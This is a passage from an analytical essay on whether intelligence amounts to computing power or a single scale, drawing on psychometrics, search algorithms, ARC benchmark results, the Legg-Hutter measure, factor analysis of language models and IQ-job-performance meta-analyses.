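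But the example starts with a mind that can write a thesis. If a student would never understand the subject at normal speed, running him 10,000 times faster would only produce confused drafts sooner. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this point in 1993 when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

Bostrom treats speed as only one form of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, lists two others. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, without necessarily being faster. A contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) estimates that an artificial neuron can operate a million times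 faster than a biological one, but adds that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter more.

Bostrom does give speed an indirect importance. He thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, because a very fast mind could spend its extra time on research into better minds. This is an argument for the weak form, but its strength depends on how much of the research is thinking. A one-year drug trial would still take a year, which would seem like 10,000 years to the fast mind.

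### Do cleverer people have faster or larger brains?

Psychologists cannot measure the computing capacity of a living brain, but they have measured several things that might be related to it. In *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing* (2008), Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies with about 53,000 participants. People who processed information faster tended to have higher intelligence scores, with an average correlation of 0.24.

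Inspection time predicts IQ somewhat better. A screen briefly shows two lines of different lengths, and the person says which is longer, taking as long as they like to answer. The researcher shortens the display until the person starts to make mistakes. John Grudnik and John Kranzler combined results from more than 4,000 people in 2001 and found an average correlation of 0.30 between shorter inspection times and higher IQ. It rose to 0.51 after they corrected for measurement error and for samples with too narrow a range of ability.

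Brain volume also correlates modestly with intelligence. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 in a 2022 analysis of more than 26,000 people. Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19 among 13,608 British adults in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019), but using only a short reasoning test probably lowered the figure.

A correlation of 0.24 means that people whose brains are two standard deviations larger than average have an average IQ of about 107. If we pick two people at random and guess that the one with the larger brain has the higher IQ, we will be right about 58 times in 100, or about 67 times if the correlation is 0.51. The relation is real, but brain size is a poor guide to how intelligent a particular person is.

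These results give the strong form little support, but they don't refute it, because volume and speed are crude measures of computing capacity and a better measure might correlate more strongly. The results can also be explained in other ways. For example, someone who pays closer attention will do better on both an inspection time task and an intelligence test. Comparisons between species raise a further difficulty. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's, so Moravec's conversion by volume would give it about three times the computing power.

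In a 2023 study using data from 650 people, Michael Schirner and colleagues found that those with higher intelligence scores took more time over difficult problems. Their brain models suggested that the slower solvers held off deciding until they had finished the earlier steps. If this is right, part of being good at hard problems is continuing to compute instead of stopping at the first plausible answer.

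### What a thousandfold faster machine gains

Suppose a program plays a game by trying every possible sequence of moves, and each player always has 30 options. There are 30 sequences of one move, 900 of two moves and 27,000 of three. Each further move multiplies the work by 30. A machine a thousand times faster can therefore search only about two moves further ahead, because 30 × 30 = 900. A machine a million times faster gains about four moves.

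Many problems grow in this way, including planning a delivery route and proving a theorem by trying every combination of steps. If intelligence were exhaustive search, enormous increases in computation would produce small increases in foresight.

Better methods can avoid most of the work. If a player considers moving her queen and sees that a pawn could take it for nothing, she can reject the move without examining the other 29 replies. Chess programs do this systematically with a method called alpha-beta pruning. An exhaustive search eight moves deep examines 30⁸, or about 656 billion, sequences. If the program happens to consider the best moves first, pruning reduces this to 30⁴ + 30⁴ − 1, or about 1.6 million, and the program still chooses the same move. Without pruning, it would need a machine about 400,000 times faster to finish the search in the same time.

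Programs can also learn which moves deserve attention. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess by playing against itself. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, winning 155 of 1,000 games and losing 6. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. But AlphaZero did much more calculation for each position, and the training that let it search fewer positions took 44 million games and thousands of specialised processors.

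### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, and that more general methods using far more computation have eventually overtaken their work. The built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then slows. He thinks search and learning are the two general methods that benefit most from additional computation.

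Chess is his first example. Most researchers in computer chess had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

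Sutton's argument supports only the weak form, although his statement that "the only thing that matters in the long run" is using computation sounds like the strong one. More computation brings success in his examples because somebody has found a method that keeps improving as computation increases. Exhaustive search is not such a method in Go, because a player often has about 250 options and a machine a thousand times faster would search fewer than two moves further ahead.

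The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had built more into the successful systems than Sutton admitted. Vision networks use convolution, which applies the same detector to every part of an image, because their designers knew that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Sutton himself names convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems keep. Both could be right about this case if a small amount of well-chosen structure helps and a large amount gets in the way.

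The lesson also gives researchers limited guidance. Somebody who accepted it in 1990 would have known to look for a general method that improves with computation, but not which of the many candidates would do so. The suitable methods are easier to identify now that they have worked.

### Intelligence as output per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, attempts to define intelligence as a measurable property of any physical system, from a logic gate to a brain. Choi starts from the idea that intelligence is computation, and defines a system's "intelligence density" as

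log *N* ÷ *C*

Here *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not make the other easier to describe. *C* is the length of a complete description of the system, including its program and stored data. A system scores highly if it can do many different things and has a short description.

For example, a table of all products of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. At about 7 bits each, Choi's rough figure, the table takes 70,000 bits. The base-2 logarithm of 10,000 is about 13.3, so the table's density is about 0.0002. The ordinary school method, with a small multiplication table and rules for carrying, takes about 800 bits and gives the same answers, so its density is about 0.017. It also works for numbers of any length. Its density is about 0.83 for two 100-digit numbers and keeps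 rising as the numbers get longer, while a table would have to grow with every new answer. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its description can stay the same size while the number of things it can do increases without limit.

This is a good account of the difference between understanding a method and memorising answers, but it doesn't support the idea that intelligence is computing power. The formula includes neither speed nor the working memory a system uses during a calculation, so a computer that multiplies a thousand times faster has the same density. Choi notes that storing common results makes a system faster but lowers its density. By this measure, a child who memorises her times tables becomes quicker but slightly less intelligent.

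Another odd result is that a program that does only multiplication has a higher density in arithmetic than a human brain, because the brain's description is so long. Choi accepts this as a trade-off for being able to do many things, and treats the ability to extend to new cases as more important than the score. Varied outputs also raise the score whether or not they are correct. The measure applies to a system that already has its method, and Choi leaves how a system acquires one to future work.

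### Skill and learning

The AI researcher François Chollet centres his definition of intelligence on the acquisition of methods. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand, they are equally skilled, but the first has learned more efficiently.

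Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks. For a single task that the system has learned to a given standard, its core is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system could not have taken directly from its practice. A system therefore scores highly if it copes with new situations despite starting with little knowledge and seeing few examples. Computation is not in this formula either, although Chollet suggests other researchers might want to measure how efficiently systems use it.

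He designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has a different rule and requires only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

In December 2024 OpenAI tested a preview of its model o3 on the puzzles. It scored 75.7% when it made six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% when it made 1,024 and used about 172 times as much computation. Earlier language models had done far worse, so this was an advance in method, but the last twelve points came from more computation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, later estimated that the higher score cost about $4,500 per puzzle.

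The price then fell sharply. A year later, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle. It has since verified 98% by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle, less than 1/8,000 of the cost of the o3 preview's best result. OpenAI itself reports 98.5% for its newer GPT-6 Astra. Prices are an imperfect measure of computation, since they also depend on how cheap chips are and what companies decide to charge. But hardware did not become thousands of times cheaper in this period, so most of the fall must have had other causes, mainly better models and methods.

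Some of this improvement may not be intelligence by Chollet's definition, because experience with similar puzzles can raise a system's score without making it better at learning something new. The o3 preview had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles. When ARC Prize tested a version of Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the colours ARC uses, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. ARC Prize inferred that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training.

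ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, makes such preparation harder. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, and a system's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with them. The best frontier model scored 0.5% at release. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and ARC Prize uses it for like-for-like comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

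The same model gained 37 points from a change in the software around it. This doesn't completely separate the effect of method from that of computation, because the model may also do different amounts of calculation under the two harnesses. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer a system's intelligence from the size of its hardware.

### Separating computation from method

Researchers who study algorithmic efficiency measure how much less computation a newer method needs to achieve the same result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of using models at a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to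 ten each year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed a factor of about three per year to better algorithms. At that rate, a little over six years of better algorithms would be equivalent to a thousandfold increase in computing power.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that computation and method contribute separately to progress. Ho's estimates imply that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested individual improvements on small models and added results from other studies, but could account for less than a factor of 100. Most of the remaining gain that they could explain came from the change to the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Its advantage over the older type grows with computation,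 so a researcher with a small computer would have gained much less from it.

The most valuable method was valuable because it could use more computation, which fits Sutton's argument well. This also means that a better method is not equivalent to a fixed increase in machine speed.

A newer model can be more capable with less training computation. *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. This is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the figures. GPT-5 did better on most tests of reasoning. Epoch attributes the reduction in computation to OpenAI finding better returns from giving a smaller model additional training in reasoning than from making the initial training larger. Epoch expected the saving to be temporary,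 because OpenAI would scale up the reasoning training once it had the hardware and experience.

If intelligence were the amount of computation used to train a model, GPT-4.5 should have been more intelligent than GPT-5. A defender of the strong form could instead count the computation a model uses when it answers, since GPT-5 often reasons at length before it replies. But later systems scored higher on ARC puzzles at a tiny fraction of the cost, which is evidence against this version too.

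These cases count much less against the weak form. Epoch also estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than on the final training of the models it released. GPT-5's lower training figure leaves out the computing OpenAI used on experiments to learn how to train it.

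## Can all minds be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

It is fairly easy to rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, because GPT-5 did better on most tests of reasoning. It is harder to rank a language model against a person, or a parrot against an octopus, because each can do things that the other can't. If intelligence is one quantity, these comparisons have an answer, even if nobody knows it yet.

### Total and partial orders

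A total order ranks every pair of items: one is above the other, or they tie. It must also be consistent, meaning that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. Ranking people by height gives a total order. A partial order is just as consistent, but it leaves some pairs unranked. If we rank the members of a family by who is descended from whom, a mother ranks above her two daughters, but the daughters are unranked relative to each other.

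Minds with several abilities form a partial order if we rank one above another only when it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Suppose three minds have these scores:

| | Language | Mathematics | Spatial reasoning | Average with equal weights | Average with language counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 55 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
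| C | 50 | 30 | 50 | 43.3 | 45.0 |

C is worse than A and B at everything, so C comes last whatever weights we choose. But the partial order doesn't rank A against B. B leads if the three abilities count equally, and A overtakes B once language counts about 17% more than each of the other abilities. The scores don't determine how much weight language should get. An employer who needs a translator has a good reason to give it more, but that reason comes from the job and not from what intelligence is.

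The number of unranked pairs depends on how closely abilities correlate. If ten abilities were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen people would be better at all ten in only one case out of 512. If each ability had a correlation of 0.5 with every other, and scores followed a bell-shaped curve, this would happen in two cases out of 11. So the positive manifold makes a single ranking less arbitrary, but most pairs of people remain unranked until somebody chooses how to weight the abilities.

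### A universal measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to use mathematics to choose the weights. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could produce, and the total, Υ(π), is the agent's intelligence.

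The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit of program length. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

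*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments that need programs of 100 bits or fewer, even though almost all environments need longer ones. A hospital would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could perform terribly in every hospital with almost no effect on its score.

A more basic problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze that needs 3 bits on one machine and a card game that needs 6. One agent scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and a second scores 0.3 and 0.8. The first agent wins by 0.116 to 0.050. On a different machine the maze might need 6 bits and the card game 3, and then the second agent wins by 0.105 to 0.039.

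Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes program lengths only by a limited amount. In sequence prediction, this limits the extra errors that a change of machine can cause. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no similar limit on how much it can change intelligence scores. In one of their examples, a single environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action there determines whether it gets full reward forever or none. If the rewarded action is to do nothing, an agent that never does anything scores above 0.999, and every agent that begins by doing something scores below 0.001.

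Leike and Hutter proved more generally that, by choosing the right machine, we can bring the score of any agent a computer could run as close as we like to the maximum. They agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, which is a reason not to choose them, but researchers have not found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. They could require that the machine be easy to describe on some standard machine, but they would still have to choose the standard machine.

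We can't solve this by dropping the weights and ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment. Leike and Hutter showed that no agent ranks above any other in this way if every computable environment counts, because whatever an agent does, some possible environment rewards exactly that and punishes the alternative. Even C would do better than A in a world that paid people for failing mathematics tests. A ranking of minds therefore depends on which environments we think matter. People mostly care about a few environments and agree about many of them, which makes this less of a problem.

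### Is there a ladder of minds?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks the ladder of minds is a myth, like the ladder of evolution that has fish at the bottom and people at the top. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and says that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at most other mental tasks.

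Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, which doesn't follow. Ability in the table above has three dimensions, but "A is more able than C" still has a clear meaning. To rule out superhuman machines, he would have to show that every machine will be worse than people at something important. He expects this because he thinks that engineers always face trade-offs and that a general-purpose mind therefore can't outperform specialised ones.

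AlphaZero is a difficult case for him because it used a general method, learning from self-play, and beat Stockfish, a program built for chess. Each trained copy still played only one game, so some of the trade-off remained. But a company could run many specialised systems together, and the combination might have no important weakness even if each system had one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. It starts from almost the same definition as Legg and Hutter's and reaches the opposite conclusion. It can be set out like this:

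1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments. The more kinds of goals and environments it covers, the more general it is.
2. There are enormously many kinds of goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others.
3. To get a single number, somebody has to sort the tasks into types, decide how much each type counts and combine the results.
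4. There is no uniquely correct way to do this. If Model X gives a system a score of 3.56, a Model Y that is about as plausible will give it a very different score.
5. A single real capacity behind performance on all the tasks would help to solve this problem, but it is not clear that one exists.
6. So any single scale of general intelligence is arbitrary.

Someone might object to the fourth step by saying that we can use human beings as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this standard keeps changing, since people stopped treating chess as the height of intellect once machines mastered it. They also think the standard is unprincipled, because apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, and people can't detect electric fields in water.

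The argument depends most on the fifth step. For humans, Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely partly on Gardner, whose claim that there are several independent intelligences did badly when Visser and her colleagues tested it. Their case is stronger for animals and machines. People who walk fast also tend to climb stairs well, but a car's speed is not evidence that it can climb stairs. Similarly, a high IQ score may be good evidence of wider ability in a person and poor evidence of it in a program.

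Even if all six steps are right and there is no uniquely correct number for a mind's intelligence, some minds still rank above others, because many comparisons give the same result under every reasonable choice of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are much narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Ranking two minds is difficult when each has large advantages over the other.

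They call artificial intelligence "strange" because it has so many cases of this kind. They borrow part of this idea from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes chatbots as savant systems, far better than people at some tasks and clearly worse at others. Schneider notes that a chatbot would have to become worse at some things to behave like a normal person. She warns that people who expect a humanlike machine before a superhuman one may be caught off guard.

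### Bostrom's three meanings

James Fodor argues that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses three different conceptions of intelligence: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He thinks each step of Bostrom's argument is plausible under one of these conceptions, but that no single conception makes every step plausible.

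Fodor's clearest example is the intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs a better machine, which then does the same. Bostrom reasons that a machine that beats people at every mental task will also beat them at designing machines. His equation for this process treats intelligence as a single variable that grows faster the larger it is. Fodor objects that if intelligence is a collection of many skills, there may be no such variable.

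Fodor has found a real gap in the argument, but several skills can grow explosively together. Suppose that skill at designing algorithms improves at a rate proportional to skill at running experiments, and vice versa. Both will then grow exponentially, although neither is intelligence as a whole. But if skill at running experiments stops improving, skill at designing algorithms will grow only at a constant rate. An explosion can therefore happen even if intelligence isn't a single quantity, but only if every skill that limits the work keeps improving.

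Fodor makes a similar objection to Bostrom's claim that a machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The claim is easy to believe of a machine that is merely good at planning, but Fodor finds it much harder to believe of one that can do everything a human mind does, including thinking critically about its own goals. But people can also think critically about their goals, and many clever people have kept terrible ones all their lives.

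### Better at most things that matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are among the best-known people to warn that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. On the book's website, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they answer no. They also accept that extra hardware will not always make an AI smarter and that its abilities may run into bottlenecks. But they don't think their warning depends on a single scale. They argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet people are far ahead of chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between machines and people.

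*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* says that generality comes in degrees, although nobody has a mature formal theory of it. The paper suggests asking how much a mind can learn rather than how much it knows. In its example, two people have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can also get to places she has never been.

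So the warning depends only on the claim that a machine could be better than people at most things that matter. "Better at most things" is a weaker relation than a partial order, and it can go round in a circle. Suppose three minds score (90, 60, 30), (60, 30, 90) and (30, 90, 60) on three equally important abilities. The first beats the second on two abilities, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. The relation therefore can't rank all minds from lowest to highest.

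The circle is not a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because they compare only two parties. The phrase "things that matter" gives them more difficulty. In a struggle for control, the things that matter are those that decide the outcome, which might include persuasion, breaking into computers, military planning or keeping the electricity on. A machine could be worse than people at most mental tasks and still be dangerous if it were much better at the decisive ones. It could also be better at nearly everything and fail because it depended on people to repair its power supply.

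The warning therefore doesn't depend on a single scale, but supporting it requires evidence about particular abilities. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a large practical gap between two kinds of mind is possible, but it doesn't show whether or when one will open between people and machines. Forecasts that extend one rising line until it crosses "human level" are much harder to defend without a single scale, because a machine can pass people in different abilities decades apart.

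### Language models have a general factor too

Researchers have recently applied factor analysis to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, or standard set of problems, as a test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the differences in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounted for 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In human tests, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 60%.

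Correlations between benchmark scores don't show that language models are closer than people to having one general power. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Similarly, if we tested children of all ages together, their shoe sizes would correlate strongly with their vocabularies, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

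Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release date. He used complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A general factor accounted for 90% of the differences. When he looked only at how much better or worse each model did than its release date would predict, the figure fell to 77%. That is still high, so time explains only part of the pattern.

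The choice of benchmarks may explain some of the rest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong factor as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. But Epoch AI found that model rankings correlate nearly as strongly between benchmarks from different categories (median 0.68) as between benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79).

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible causes of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. This repeats the dispute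 between Spearman and Thomson, except that companies can now decide which abilities to work on.

### What remains after the general factor

If models differed only in the general factor, removing it would leave only noise. Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component, which it jokingly called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models had the highest values. Models with high values were good at agentic tasks, which require a series of actions with software, and worse at understanding images and at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits what is known of Anthropic's priorities, so Epoch treats it as slight evidence for the contingent world.

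Krakauer found two clusters of abilities after removing the general factor. Competition mathematics correlated with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with programming (0.53). Seven of the ten correlations were negative, including the one between school arithmetic and advanced science (−0.80). He infers that models gain some abilities at the expense of others.

The negative correlations are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Krakauer's general factor gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so removing it is much like subtracting a pupil's average mark from each of her marks. The remainders must then add up to zero, so if she is above her own average in French, she must be below it in something else. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

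The clusters could still be real, since arithmetic doesn't determine which tests go together. But there were only 19 models, and Krakauer reports that a second factor did not pass a test against chance. He also found that the general factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the next six months, which he attributes to companies specialising. Each group had only seven models, too few to be confident that anything changed.

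### One number for every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks in a single score for each model. It assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

Here *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.2, a model ten points more capable should score 88%, and a further ten points should raise its score only to 98%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the known results, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they took different tests.

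Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says that its absolute values mean nothing on their own. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. But it claims that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps, as they do for IQ. One could stretch the top of the scale and adjust the curves to match, and every model would keep its rank and its expected benchmark scores.

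A single score also hides differences between models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field, and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails on easy tasks and the other fails only on the hardest. They propose measuring how widely and reliably a model performs, without assuming that one underlying intelligence explains its performance. But their measure averages over a range of tasks, so somebody still has to decide which tasks to include and how often to include each one.

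The index works best for comparing language models with one another. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add people to the scale in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). Most people solve nearly all of the abstract puzzles that are hard for many models, but do no better than guessing on advanced science questions that many models answer well. A single score can't reflect both results, so the one-scale version had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

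The researchers then gave each person or model four scores, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-and-answer tests. The four scores were much better than a single score at predicting results that the researchers had held back. At the end of August 2026, the best models outscored every human group in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the best model scored 94.6%, while experts scored 81.2% in their own fields. But the models still scored below the experts on abstract puzzles.

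These results are uncertain, because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-takers and benchmarks. They had to make assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a skilled non-expert at everything. Four of their ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently and put the best models below even the average person on abstract puzzles. Either way, the best models and human experts could not be ranked against each other, as with A and B.

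## What does a high intelligence score predict about work and leadership?

A score that combines several abilities may still help to predict what people will do with them. The best support for the good-use claim, that a mind with more intelligence makes better decisions, comes from studies that followed people for years after an intelligence test and recorded how they did at school, at work and in old age. The largest body of evidence is about work.

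### Ability and job performance

In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) compared 19 methods of choosing staff. They used meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, to estimate how well each method predicts job performance. Tests of general mental ability correlated at 0.51 with performance, compared with 0.10 for years of education and 0.02 for handwriting analysis. Work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, did slightly better than ability tests at 0.54, but they suit only people who already know the work.

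The figure of 0.51 came from John Hunter's study for the US Department of Labor, which covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation was 0.23 in unskilled jobs, 0.40 in semi-skilled jobs, 0.51 in jobs of medium complexity and 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs. We would expect this pattern if the good-use claim is true, because complex jobs usually involve more decisions.

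### Why 0.51 became 0.31

The correlation Hunter observed in jobs of medium complexity was only 0.28, and he made two corrections to it. The first was for errors in measuring performance, which was mostly judged by supervisors' ratings. Supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings would correlate at 0.60. Dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36.

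The second correction was for range restriction. Suppose a courier firm gives all its applicants a map-reading test and hires the top half. The worst map-readers, who would have got lost every day, never become couriers. The couriers' test scores lie close together, so differences in their performance depend more on other things, such as punctuality. The correlation between scores and performance is therefore lower among the couriers than it would have been among all the applicants. Since employers have to choose among applicants, psychologists try to estimate the higher figure. The standard formula is

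corrected *r* = *U* × *r* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

Here *U* is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation of the employees' scores. If scores vary equally in both groups, *U* is 1 and the correction changes nothing. With Hunter's value of about 1.5, the correction raises 0.36 to about 0.50, close to the 0.51 he published.

But Hunter had no scores for applicants, so he pooled the employees from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores instead. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that his value of *U* was implausible. About 80% of the studies had tested people who already had the job, and in the others the employers never saw the scores. If the courier firm had hired by interview, the couriers' map-reading scores would be closer together than the applicants'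 only to the extent that people who interview well also read maps well. Correlations between different hiring methods rarely exceed 0.50. At that level, even a firm that hires one applicant in five reduces the standard deviation of the test scores by no more than 10%.

Sackett and colleagues therefore left out the correction for range restriction, which brought the figure back down to 0.36. They then included jobs of every level of complexity, newer American studies, and studies from Britain and the rest of Europe, and the average fell to 0.31. Leaving out the correction therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the total fall from 0.51. They acknowledged that they had used the mistaken methods in their own research and taught them to their students.

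*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) found an even lower corrected correlation, 0.22. This meta-analysis used only studies from this century, covering 40,740 people in 153 samples.

As with brain size, we can turn each correlation into the chance that the higher scorer of two people chosen at random also does the job better. If both measures follow a bell-shaped curve, the chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the arcsine in radians.

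| Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer performs better | Predicted performance of someone with an IQ of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 67% | better than 85% of people |
| 0.31 | 60% | better than 73% of people |
| 0.22 | 57% | better than 67% of people |

An employer who hires hundreds of people can gain a lot from a small improvement in selection. Schmidt and Hunter put the standard deviation of output in skilled jobs at 32% of the average. Workers one standard deviation above average in ability should therefore produce about 16% more than average if the correlation between ability and job performance is 0.51, and about 10% more if it is 0.31. But a family choosing between two cousins for a position learns much less from their scores.

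### The dispute since 2022

Several psychologists defended the higher figure. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*, challenged the advice not to correct studies of existing employees. Other critics argued that a correction is necessary if employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores, whatever caused the difference, and that a deliberately cautious estimate is still biased. In 2006, Hunter, Schmidt and Le had argued that the estimates in earlier meta-analyses were about 25% too low because they used the wrong formula for indirect selection.

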